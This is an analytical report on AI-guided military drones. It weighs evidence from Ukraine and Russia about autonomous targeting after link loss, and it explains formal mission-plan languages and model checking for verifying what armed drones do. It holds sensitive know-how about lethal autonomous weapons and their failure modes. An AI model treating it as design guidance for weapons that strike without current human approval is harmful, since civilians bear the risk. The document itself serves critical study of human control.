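Accounts of the operator's role differ. UNIAN describes a person who finds a target, selects it and marks it for the guidance software. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that a Hornet can spot targets by itself and that its operator only approves them. In both accounts a person selects or approves the target before the attack, but in the second, software does the searching. The two accounts might describe different ways of using the same drone.

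The use of drones with AI features has grown quickly from a low base. CSIS says Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it obtained that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By August 2026, machine vision was in use at scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), but only to lock onto targets that operators had chosen.

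Some manufacturers do not want their weapons to continue an attack after losing contact with the operator. Origin Robotics, a Latvian supplier to Ukraine, makes an interceptor called Blaze that homes in on aircraft by itself after a person approves the attack. If the link breaks, Blaze destroys itself. Jamming can therefore stop an attack, but a person can call off the attack for as long as it continues.

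### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack air bases in what it called Operation Spiderweb. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* says remote pilots in Ukraine launched the drones simultaneously. Two of the bases, in Irkutsk and the Murmansk region, were 4,300 km and 1,800 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said the attack hit 41 aircraft.

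Ukraine also said that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along planned routes. According to the Ukrainian account in UNIAN, their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected their targets. If this is accurate, the operation combined remote control with attacks on planned locations. Because the claim covers only some of the drones, we can't tell from it how many of the 41 aircraft, if any, were hit by a drone that had lost its signal.

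An air base is also an unusually favourable target for a strike without operator contact. Parked aircraft can leave only by taking off, have distinctive shapes, and resemble few civilian objects nearby. An hour-old plan may still be accurate there, whereas one for striking a truck on a public road would be almost useless.

People selected the targets if planners assigned each drone to a particular parked bomber, but software helped select them if a drone could attack any suitable aircraft on the base. Ukraine said the warheads activated when they detected a target, which could be true in either case.

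### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and several people from Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed that they were correct. Because these people use or sell the technology, their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of flights.

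"Success" also has a loose meaning here. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily a vulnerable part. A pilot aiming for the thinnest armour may have a harder task than the guidance system that replaces him.

The gain from onboard guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS says that most missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones have a 10 to 15% success rate, while highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled operators achieve, which is less than the three- to fourfold improvement CSIS gives overall. Onboard guidance appears to help weaker pilots most, which is valuable to an army that has to train many of them quickly.

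It is also unclear which flights are included in the success rate. Suppose a force launches 100 guided drones and loses 40 before they come within sight of a target. The other 60 lock on, and 45 hit. The success rate is 75% per lock but 45% per launch. If piloted drones hit on 15% of launches, guidance has tripled the success rate per launch, but comparing 75% with 15% would make the improvement look fivefold.

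CSIS also says that one or two guided drones can do work that previously took eight or nine. The percentages imply roughly the same numbers, since one success takes an average of about eight attempts at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. The drone counts might therefore just be the percentages in another form.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported in November 2024 that early tests found automated pilots far more likely to hit their targets. This report and Zhluktenko's account make it very likely that onboard guidance helps. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because crews may save guided drones for better conditions or more visible targets.

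A fair trial would use the same drones and targets, choose at random which flights used guidance, and count every launch. If the true success rates were 15% without guidance and 75% with it, 20 flights of each kind would be enough, because they would produce about 3 and 15 hits, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. These success rates don't include wrongful attacks, which would take hundreds of flights to measure, as the earlier calculation showed.

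Manufacturers' figures usually describe what a system may be able to do under suitable conditions, but not how often it succeeds in combat, including in smoke, rain or jamming. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, says its guidance kit is precise to about 90 cm and can hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h. The corresponding speed for VGI-9 is 80 km/h.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's attack cycle. The operator still chooses the target and orders the attack. The 95% figure is a poor measure of human control, because choosing the target may be a small part of the work but carry most of the responsibility.

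### Mistakes that a lock can preserve

An operator can select the wrong object, especially when the video is poor. CSIS notes that analogue video remains common because it is cheap and reliable, despite its low resolution. While the link works, the operator can look again as the drone approaches and correct the mistake. After the link fails, better tracking makes the drone more likely to stay on the wrong vehicle.

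Tracking can also fail. If a truck travelling at 40 km/h disappears behind trees for 10 seconds, it may reappear 110 m away. The drone could break off, continue toward the last position, or search for a similar truck. Searching might raise the hit rate, but the software would be deciding which truck to attack. A commander who approved a lock on one vehicle may not have approved letting the software choose the target.

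Both sides use decoys such as inflatable tanks and false artillery. CSIS says AI software helps counter decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles for recognition algorithms. Both can be true if software handles decoys like those in its training data and struggles with new ones. Developers keep retraining their models on recent battlefield data. Hitting a decoy usually wastes a drone without harming a civilian, though the hit could also be counted as a success in the statistics.

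The hardest case is a target that looks the same but no longer justifies an attack. Soldiers may surrender or abandon a vehicle, and civilians may come close to it. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that onboard AI compares camera images with stored examples and steers toward a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. For example, ZIR's software can recognize a minivan, but it can't tell from that who is driving.

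The thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, an American reconnaissance drone, lets an operator judge whether a vehicle has been running recently or is abandoned. The operator can use that information before selecting a target, but once a weapon is out of contact, better sensors help only if its software can recognize when to break off the attack. Recognizing a surrender is much harder than recognizing a tank, and the hit rates above are not evidence that any of these systems can do it.

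### Claims of full autonomy

Zhluktenko says people are still substantially involved in controlling all the systems on the battlefield. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports Ukraine's position that a person must decide on every strike. These statements fit most of the evidence about drones in regular use, but reports of experiments suggest some exceptions.

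New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported on June 10, 2026 that Ukraine had tested drones two years earlier that would destroy anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a single test mission and quotes its source, a Ukrainian defence industry figure named Kokhanovskyy: "Everything it sees will be killed." He also said the drones had no connection and sent no video. If so, evidence of the reported deaths near Chasiv Yar would have to come from another source, such as video from a separate drone.

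Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described the account as unconfirmed in August. The claim is plausible because a drone does not need advanced technology to search an area and home in on whatever matches a target description. But one industry insider's statement, made two years after the test, is not enough to establish that the drones chose and killed soldiers. Even if he is right, the test involved only ten drones, and operators could still have chosen nearly all targets in the wider war.

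Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has acknowledged more recent tests, in occupied Crimea, of systems that select their own targets. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that, once near it, the drone chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, using software trained to recognize them.

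Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the Russian drones but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the civilians was in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas alone do not prove software chose the target, since a drone on a preset route would look the same. The stronger evidence is unencrypted code that, according to Ukrainian officials, showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

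Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the reporters' photographs were its product. This shows that the drones could process images on board, but not how they chose targets. Meduza notes that the photographs show two drones other than the one that killed the civilians. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and many other outlets repeated the finding, but they relied on the same investigation.

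On present evidence, software probably chose the final aim point. But describing the attack as "guided entirely by AI" is misleading, because people chose the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

The drone crashed into a wall before it reached the petrol station, so the deaths are not evidence that it recognized the wrong object. A piloted drone could have hit the same wall. If the software had worked as the investigators think its programmers intended, the drone would have struck a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, so better recognition would not have made such an attack safer.

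## Writing mission plans that commanders can read and machines can execute

A weapon that has lost contact can follow only the orders it already carries, so a commander needs to know beforehand what those orders will make it do. Most commanders can't learn this from program code because they can't read it. They can read ordinary written orders, but these leave gaps that people fill with judgment and a machine can't.

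Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the U.S. Navy's graduate university, have spent decades developing a mission plan format that commanders can read and machines can execute. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) argue that orders should first make sense to the people legally responsible for them, and then run reliably on a robot. Later versions of their method break a mission into a finite set of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or the impending violation of a constraint, and the plan names the next goal for each outcome.

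### Three levels of control

The researchers divided the vehicle's software much as a submarine's crew is divided. They call this 1993 design the Rational Behavior Model.

| Level | Counterpart on a submarine | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Chooses the next goal |
| Tactical | Watch officers | Carries out the goal, for example by planning a search |
| Execution | Enlisted crew | Controls the rudder, diving planes and engine in real time |

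The strategic level does no numerical computation and does not track time or location. It orders a goal, waits for the result and looks up the next goal. The tactical level tracks the vehicle's surroundings, so it is the first to detect that a constraint might be violated.

This division limits how much a commander must understand. Sonar processing and route planning stay at the tactical level, where Brutzman and colleagues would also accept experimental AI. They reject AI for the strategic level, at least for now, because they consider it too unpredictable for an operator to take responsibility for its choices.

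### The five-goal mission

The school's standard example is an underwater vehicle that searches two areas, takes an environmental sample and meets another vehicle. The table shows the version in which each goal has two outcomes.

| Goal | After success | After failure | Possible sequences from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 18 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | 10 |
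| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 8 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 4 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission abort | 2 |

The last column is easiest to work out from the bottom up. Goal 5 can end in two ways. Both outcomes of Goal 4 lead to Goal 5, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 sequences. Both outcomes of Goal 3 lead to Goal 4, which makes 2 × 4 = 8. Goal 2 leads either to Goal 3 or straight to Goal 5, so it has 8 + 2 = 10. Goal 1 leads to Goal 2 or Goal 3, so the whole mission has 10 + 8 = 18 sequences.

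The plan also has constraints. Throughout the mission, the vehicle must know its position accurately enough, its safety equipment must work, and it must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 m. Its mission equipment must work during Goals 1 to 3. During the first four goals, it must stay either 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 m deep. It must also keep 1,000 m away from any surface vessel it detects.

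Even when a constraint is easy to read, the reader needs relevant knowledge to recognize what it fails to prevent. A vehicle 21 m down in the middle of a shipping lane satisfies the depth limit but could be in the path of a large tanker. The rule about detected vessels might prevent a collision.

### The third outcome

In the 2013 version, a constraint violation counted as failure, just like an unsuccessful search. But a vehicle that finds nothing in Area A should probably move on to Area B, while one that can no longer determine its position should probably not start another search. Brutzman and colleagues suggested a separate outcome for constraint violations as a possible extension and later adopted it. In the three-outcome version of the mission, a violation during Goal 1 sends the vehicle straight to the meeting in Area C.

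*Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) later extends the third outcome to cases where a goal runs out of time or the vehicle can't determine whether it succeeded. Elsewhere the same team has treated running out of time as ordinary failure. Planners need to settle on one convention, because if Goal 1 runs out of time, the choice determines whether the vehicle goes to Area B or Area C.

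With three possible outcomes per goal, five goals allow at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences. The actual number is lower because some branches skip goals. Suppose a violation in Goal 2 sends the vehicle home, a violation in Goal 3 or 4 sends it to the next goal, and a violation in Goal 5 aborts the mission. Counting back from Goal 5 then gives 3, 9, 27, 33 and finally 69 sequences for the whole mission.

### The command language

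The Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) stores such a plan as XML, a plain-text format that labels each item of data. In an example from Brutzman and colleagues, the search of Area A carries the labels nextOnSucceed="goal2" and nextOnFail="goal3", which anyone who can follow the table above can also follow.

AVCL has twelve types of strategic goal, including Search, Patrol, Rendezvous, Jam and Attack. A goal specifies a result and leaves the method to the tactical level. For example, a search goal can define a 500 by 3,000 m box and require an 80% chance of detecting a target, and the tactical software then chooses the track. Separate commands cover simpler actions, such as holding a course or changing depth, and closely match the orders a ship's officer would give.

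A short vocabulary is easy to learn but fits some tasks badly. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues found "SampleEnvironment" an awkward name for scanning for ships. They also noted that "MonitorTransmissions" needed to distinguish transmitting from receiving, which is important for a force that wants to stay silent.

Converters can turn an AVCL plan into other languages, so the same orders could run on different robots. Each converter can also introduce an error, so the vehicle may run a different plan from the one the commander approved. The researchers therefore require that a plan's meaning stay the same between approval and execution.

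### The plan as a mathematical object

The Mission Execution Automaton gives the plan an exact form. In slightly simplified notation, it consists of:

- Q, a finite set of states, which here are the five goals and the two endings
- R, the set of responses: success, failure and constraint
- γ, a function that gives the order to send to the tactical level in each state
- δ, the transition function, which gives the next state
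- q₀, the starting state, here Goal 1
- F, the set of final states, here "mission complete" and "mission abort"

The transition function has the form

δ: (Q \ F) × R → Q

which means that every combination of an unfinished goal and a response leads to exactly one next state. For example, δ(Goal 1, failure) = Goal 3, and δ(Goal 5, success) = mission complete.

A program called the Mission Execution Engine runs the automaton. It sends the order for the current goal, waits for a response, looks up the next state and repeats this until it reaches a final state. In Prolog, a logic programming language, the engine takes 14 lines and the five-goal mission another 28.

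Brutzman and colleagues present the automaton as a generalization of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. In their version, a vehicle or a person can take the place of the tape. Nobody can exhaustively test arbitrary programs for a machine this general, but missions are testable because the researchers restrict them to a finite number of goals, a few responses and no loops.

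The ban on loops proved hard to keep. When the team wrote a mission against pirates for its 2020 report, it concluded that some repetition was necessary and that every loop needed an exit condition. If a goal may repeat at most three times, a planner can write it out as three separate goals, which makes the plan finite again but adds more paths.

The automaton also keeps no record of earlier results, so after Goal 3 the vehicle heads for the same meeting whether or not it found anything in Area B. A commander who wanted the meeting to depend on the search result would need two versions of Goal 4.

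### Checking that the orders fit together

The Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its concepts relate, checks the plan's structure before anyone runs it. Under these rules, a mission starts with exactly one goal, each goal has at most one successor for each outcome, and a constraint on the whole mission applies to every goal in it. A vehicle qualifies for a mission only if it can perform every goal and recognize every constraint. The check would therefore reject the five-goal mission for a vehicle that could not detect surface vessels.

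Consistency is easier to check than completeness. A limit of one successor exposes two conflicting instructions for the same failure, but not a missing one. The rules use the Web Ontology Language, which treats missing information as unknown instead of false, so an omission is not a contradiction. Brutzman and colleagues wrote separate queries that list the branches of each goal, which can reveal the gap. The language also has no direct way to ban loops, so ordinary software has to check for them.

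The ontology relies on what planners enter. If a planner records that a vehicle can detect ships at 5,000 m, the check accepts the figure, even if the sonar reaches only half that distance in rough water.

### What a commander learns from rehearsal

A commander can rehearse the plan by playing the part of the vehicle. The program presents a goal, the commander types in an outcome, and the program presents the next goal. At one minute per sequence, rehearsing every sequence in the two-outcome version takes 18 minutes.

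In a transcript from Brutzman and colleagues, the vehicle fails to obtain its sample and returns home, and the program reports "Mission succeeded". The message means only that the vehicle came back. Nine of the 18 sequences end this way, including one in which both searches and the meeting fail. A mission would count as failed if the vehicle completed every task but could not get home.

The rehearsal also shows that the plan handles two similar failures differently. If the search of Area A fails, the plan cancels only the sample, but if the sample fails, it cancels both the search of Area B and the meeting. Vehicle 2 may then wait in Area C for a partner that has returned home. The commander may have a good reason for this difference, but it is easy to overlook in a list of orders.

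Constraints can produce a worse result. Suppose a piece of safety equipment breaks during Goal 1 and stays broken. The vehicle moves on to Goal 4, but the same fault immediately ends that goal and then Goal 5, so the mission aborts before the vehicle has turned for home. A commander who saw this might relax the constraint for the return journey. The commander should also ask what the vehicle does when it aborts, since surfacing and sinking have very different consequences.

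Finally, rehearsal can uncover a mismatch between the orders and the program. Under a rule in the 2013 paper, a vehicle that cannot search Area A ethically should go to Goal 4. The paper lists Goal 4 as the meeting with the other vehicle, but the program in the accompanying transcript sends the vehicle to search Area B. The program may number its goals differently, but at sea the mismatch would send the vehicle to the wrong place.

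Rehearsal by hand soon becomes impractical as goals are added. Rehearsing all 243 sequences would take about four hours at one minute each. Twenty goals with three outcomes each allow up to 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion, which would take 110 years at one per second. A computer can search far faster, but someone has to specify the requirements it should check. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold, eventually happen, or hold until something else happens.

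### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees are another way to write a plan. Game developers made them popular for controlling computer characters, and robotics engineers later adopted them. The program repeatedly works down from the top of the tree to individual actions and tests, each of which returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

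A designer could constrain a search by putting the test "Is the position accurate enough?" before it in a sequence. If the program repeats that test on every pass, it can stop the search as soon as the position is no longer accurate enough. To add another constraint, the designer inserts one more test, whereas the writer of a goal table may have to choose a new destination for every goal.

The route through a mission is easier to read in the goal table than in a behaviour tree, because the table names the next goal, while a reader of the tree has to work it out from the types of node and their order. A standard tree also has no separate outcome for constraint violations, so it returns failure for both a broken constraint and an empty search area unless the designer adds a way to tell them apart. A plan can combine the two formats, with a short table for the commander and a behaviour tree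 to carry out each goal.

### Can people supervise without constant contact?

Brutzman and colleagues claim that people can ethically supervise autonomous systems "without constant communications". Supervision in the usual sense stops when the link fails. After that, the method is closer to delegation, in which a person approves tasks and limits in advance and the vehicle keeps to them.

The researchers reply that navies have always worked this way. Commanders are responsible for ships they may be unable to contact, so they give clear orders to qualified crews. This is a good argument for clear orders. But unlike a machine executing a finite list of goals, a ship's captain can recognize when an order no longer makes sense.

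The claim rests on four premises, the first of which is that the vehicle's basic behaviours can be trusted. The plan can order a search only if the tactical software can carry one out. That software may contain loops and keep a growing record of where it has been, so testers can't run every case as they can with the five goals. The researchers accept this and set a time limit, so that a search that never finishes counts as a failure, for which the plan has a branch. Brutzman and colleagues also want the Navy to qualify vehicles much as it qualifies sailors, including tests that try to provoke them into breaking constraints. Only good testing can catch software that finishes on time but does the wrong thing.

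The vehicle must also recognize success and failure. Suppose Areas A and B each contain one object, and each search has an 80% chance of finding it. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If success means covering the whole area, the vehicle reports success even when it misses the object. If it means finding the object, the vehicle can't distinguish a miss from an empty area. The researchers address this with the third outcome, which a vehicle can return when the result is unclear. This works if the software detects that its result is uncertain, but not if it classifies a decoy as a ship with high confidence.

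Constraints also have to be measurable. Brutzman and colleagues require each one to have a yes-or-no answer, which suits limits on depth or distance. It is harder to write such a constraint for proportionality, which the law of war also requires and which limits civilian harm relative to the military gain. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that this involves "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable concerns".

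They answer that the vehicle should not judge such matters. If an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve, for example, the vehicle can return to base or refer the decision to a commander. They add that there are few civilians underwater to harm. This is a fair defence for an underwater vehicle, but the team's 2020 scenarios include pirates and a hospital ship on the surface, where civilians are much more common. A vehicle out of contact also could not refer the decision to a commander, so it would have to give up the pursuit.

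Even a measurable constraint may depend on a forecast, because the vehicle has to react before a violation occurs. Suppose a ship at 8 m/s is heading straight for a vehicle that can manage 2 m/s. If the vehicle takes its best heading, the ship will pass it at a quarter of the distance that separated them when the vehicle started to move. To stay 1,000 m away, the vehicle must react while the ship is still 4,000 m off. If it detects the ship at 5,000 m, it has about two minutes to decide, and the forecast it relies on will be wrong if the ship turns.

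The last premise is that the branches are complete. Every goal has a next step for every response, so the vehicle always has an instruction. However, different events can produce the same response. A failed motor, an empty search area and an unexpected obstacle may all count as failure and send the vehicle to Area B. The researchers answer that a few simple outcomes make tasks clear, and that a person has approved the goal at the end of every branch. That is true, but the person approved it without knowing which of these events would occur.

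Some critics argue that when a machine itself makes a lethal decision, no commander, operator or manufacturer can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Brutzman and colleagues reply that, under their method, a mission specialist who has tested the orders exhaustively can accept legal accountability for any errors in them. This is reasonable for the orders, but someone else would have to answer for other errors, such as a sonar program misidentifying a ship.

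### What ran in simulation and what went to sea

The school's first vehicle, Phoenix, was about 1.8 m long and went to sea in the mid-1990s with the three-level software. Its strategic level derived actions from rules and facts, with no branches for failed goals. Phoenix performed well, but Brutzman and colleagues say they learned from it that nobody can, in general, prove such a controller correct for a given mission.

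Its larger successor, Aries, followed in the early 2000s, with mission plans that had explicit goals and branches. It carried out missions in Monterey Bay in which each goal had two outcomes, and the researchers say they checked all possible outcomes to show that the missions worked as intended. This is good evidence that a vehicle can carry out a branching plan at sea.

Neither vehicle carried run-time ethical constraints, so these trials did not test the part of the method that matters most for weapons. The researchers tried the three-outcome version only in software, running the five-goal mission in Prolog and in a combat simulation that the U.S. Army and Marine Corps use for analysis. By 2020, the team had also run an eight-phase mission to rescue a sailor overboard, with a person entering the outcomes. In its report, the team left automated testing of every path and further field experiments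 for future work.

Rehearsal cannot replace those experiments, because the person at the keyboard supplies the answer that the vehicle would have to find itself. A useful sea trial would degrade the vehicle's navigation or send a ship toward it, and record whether the vehicle reported that a constraint was at risk before breaking it.

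## Checking a mission plan before launch

A commander who rehearses a plan by hand follows one sequence of events at a time, and a plan with twenty goals can have billions of sequences. Most of them pass through the same situations, though. The five-goal mission has only seven situations (its five goals and two endings), and a similar plan with twenty goals has 22. Model checking automatically searches every state of a simplified model for a violation of a stated property. Because many sequences lead to the same state, it doesn't have to repeat the work for each sequence.

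Engineers first build a finite model of the plan, the vehicle and its surroundings, and write down the properties it must have. A program called a model checker then searches the states that the model can reach. Humphrey and Muñoz describe three possible results in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*. The checker may show that a property holds throughout the model. It may find a violation and print a counterexample, which is the series of steps that leads to the violation. Or it may run out of time or memory before reaching an answer. After a counterexample, engineers fix whatever was wrong and run the checker again.

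### A model with 600 states

Suppose an armed drone flies along a route, looks for a target, and may attack only if an operator has authorized it. A small model of this mission could use five variables.

| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Waypoints 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Link | Working, lost | 2 |
| Battery | Empty, low, half, high, full | 5 |
| Target | Not found, in view, out of view again | 3 |
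| Authorization | Not given, given | 2 |

These allow 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 600 states. Releasing a weapon is an action that the plan specifies in some of these states, so it needs no variable of its own.

The model also needs rules for moving from one state to the next. The drone controls when it flies to the next waypoint, but not whether the link fails or a target appears, so the model includes both outcomes for each of those events. If the link may work or fail and a target may or may not appear, one state has four possible successors, and the checker follows all four.

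Engineers state the required properties in temporal logic. Its three most useful operators are "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U).

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □(release → authorized) | Whenever the drone releases a weapon, it has authorization |
| ◇(waypoint 10) | At some point, the drone reaches waypoint 10 |
| (not release) U authorized | The drone releases nothing until it has authorization, and the authorization does come |

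The last row uses the standard definition of "until", which requires the second condition to come true at some point. A mission in which the operator never authorizes an attack therefore violates the property, even if the drone returns without releasing its weapon. "Until" also stops applying once the operator gives authorization, so if the operator later withdraws it, only the "always" property forbids a release. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a drone that is hours late to waypoint 10 still satisfies the second property.

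To check "no release without authorization", the checker starts with the drone at waypoint 1, with a working link, a full battery, no target and no authorization. It lists every possible next state, tests the property in each, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more.

Suppose the planner wants the drone to finish an authorized attack if the link fails, and writes this rule: at waypoint 8, if the link is lost and the target is in view, release the weapon. The checker finds a counterexample that ends as follows.

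| Waypoint | Link | Battery | Target | Authorization | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Working | Half | Not found | Not given | Fly on |
| 7 | Lost | Half | Not found | Not given | Fly on |
| 8 | Lost | Low | In view | Not given | Release |

The planner had assumed that the link would fail after the operator authorized the attack, but here it fails before the drone has found a target. Adding "and authorization has been given" to the rule fixes the plan, and a second search finds no violation in any reachable state.

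### A plan that passes and is still wrong

Suppose the drone now spots a military truck standing alone beside a road. At waypoint 6, the operator authorizes an attack, and then the link fails. By the time the drone reaches waypoint 8, a bus full of civilians has stopped next to the truck. The target is in view and the attack is authorized, so the drone releases the weapon.

The plan passed verification because it meets its specification, but it failed validation. The commander wanted a person to approve the attack in the circumstances at the time of the attack, and the specification requires only that somebody approved it earlier. A more thorough search would not help, because none of the 600 combinations includes a bus.

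Planners could make the authorization expire. The model would then need four authorization states instead of two (none, under one minute old, one to two minutes old, and expired), which would double the number of combinations to 1,200. The checker could then find any path on which the drone attacks with an expired authorization. An expiry time limits how much the situation can change after authorization, but a bus can still arrive within two minutes. Adding a variable for whether civilians are nearby would double the number again, to 2,400, and would help only if the drone could detect civilians reliably.

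Dinh and Holvoet found similar gaps in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, where they checked the software of a drone that inspects pylons. The drone had to land only in approved zones, never fly without permission, warn its operator of problems such as a low battery, and normally complete the inspection. They first checked each of these properties without any assumptions about the drone's surroundings. Whenever a counterexample showed that a property needed an assumption, they added the assumption and checked again, until the property held.

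The proofs about the mission plan assume, among other things, that nobody withdraws permission to start once it has been given and that the link is never lost. These assumptions may be reasonable for a civilian inspection, but a military drone facing a jammer can't rely on keeping its link. Each added assumption makes a property easier to prove but means the proof applies to fewer missions. A commander can judge whether each assumption is likely to hold on the day, so the list of assumptions is at least as useful to the commander as the proof.

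### How the number of states grows

Two drones like the one in the example have 600 × 600 = 360,000 combined states, because each state of one can occur with any state of the other. The table shows how long a checker would need if it examined a million combined states per second and the drones could reach every one.

| Drones | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Under 0.001 s |
| 2 | 360,000 | 0.36 s |
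| 3 | 216 million | 3.6 minutes |
| 4 | 130 billion | 36 hours |
| 5 | 78 trillion | 2.5 years |

Most models can reach only a small part of the possible combinations of their variables' values. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) models a surveillance boat that runs on solar, wind and diesel power. The values the paper lists for the boat, its control station and its surroundings allow about 51 million combinations. The model could reach only about 209,000 of them, and the check took 0.632 s.

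The number of states does not reliably indicate how hard a plan is to check. Dinh and Holvoet's drone model had 16 variables with two or three values each, giving 221,184 combinations, close to the number of reachable states in the boat model. Yet three of the five model checkers tested could not prove any of the four properties within 20 minutes. One likely reason is that the surroundings could change freely at every step. If any state can follow any other, there are about 49 billion possible transitions.

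The two successful tools avoided listing the states one by one. NuSMV represents large sets of states compactly, and it proved each property in less than a second. Alloy turns the search into a logic problem for a separate solver. It took one to four seconds per property, but it searched only for counterexamples of up to 50 steps, so it could have missed a longer one.

Small changes to the rules can also greatly increase the time needed to find a plan. In *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu used NuSMV at the Air Force Research Laboratory to find plans for four drones on a five-by-five grid. Going from two to four rules that keep pairs of drones apart raised one algorithm's run time from 0.55 s to 492 s. A second algorithm took less than 0.3 s throughout, but it was slower than the first on a simpler task without those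 rules.

Engineers can always make a search smaller by leaving details out of the model. This is safe only if those details don't affect the property being checked, which the checker can't determine.

### Faults in the design

Humphrey and Muñoz distinguish three causes of a counterexample. The design may be faulty, the property may not express what its writer meant, or the model may not match the system. If the design is faulty, engineers should change the vehicle's software. In the other two cases, changing the software could make it worse.

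Humphrey and Muñoz were looking for a design fault in ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for keeping uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic and out of forbidden areas. ICAROUS should have started its flight plan automatically after takeoff but did not, and the developers had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz modelled the decision-making and guidance modules in Spin, a model checker, using a plan with six waypoints.

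In the first version of the model, the flight never finished because the flight plan could start only when a variable changed to "flight", and nothing in the software changed it. After the first repair, the software sent the same flight plan repeatedly. Checking a property that required the software to send the plan exactly once produced a counterexample, which showed that the condition for starting the plan stayed true after the plan had started. After the second repair, the software ended the flight-plan routine without running its closing instructions when landing took priority. A third repair fixed this.

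All the properties then held, including one that used "until" to rule out a landing before the end of the route. But Spin could not finish checking whether the aircraft visited every waypoint in the right order, even with much more memory, so Humphrey and Muñoz checked only the order of the last two.

They then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 tests. The failed test involved the module that monitors other traffic, which they had left out of the model. This is good evidence that model checking can find faults developers have only worked around, but also that a repair that is correct in the model can cause problems elsewhere.

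The model also represented ICAROUS as it runs in a fast simulator, where the modules take turns. On an aircraft, the modules run at the same time and their messages can arrive in different orders, which occasionally makes tests fail. Spin is well suited to finding such faults, but they could not occur in this model.

A model checker can also find faults that simulated flights miss. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues tested software that makes high-level decisions for a simulated aircraft. They wrote 23 properties based on the British Rules of the Air and good piloting practice, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. An earlier study by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, used Spin to check a basic controller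 against a selection of the same rules.

One of the 23 properties required the software to eventually delete every stored fuel reading. The software took a reading at three points in the flight but deleted it after only two of them. An old reading could therefore remain beside a new one, and the software might have approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights never revealed the fault because the aircraft always carried enough. The checker found it in under six minutes, since it could stop at the first violation, but took almost two hours to confirm the repair because it had to check every path.

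### Faults in the property

Niu and colleagues checked 14 properties for their boat, and three failed. The team examined the counterexamples and judged the boat's behaviour reasonable in each one.

| Required behaviour | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| After avoiding another vessel, continue at normal speed | The battery was full and power was plentiful, so the boat sped up |
| After receiving new waypoints, follow the new path | The boat first had to avoid another vessel |
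| If the link fails on the way, hold position | The boat first had to avoid another vessel |

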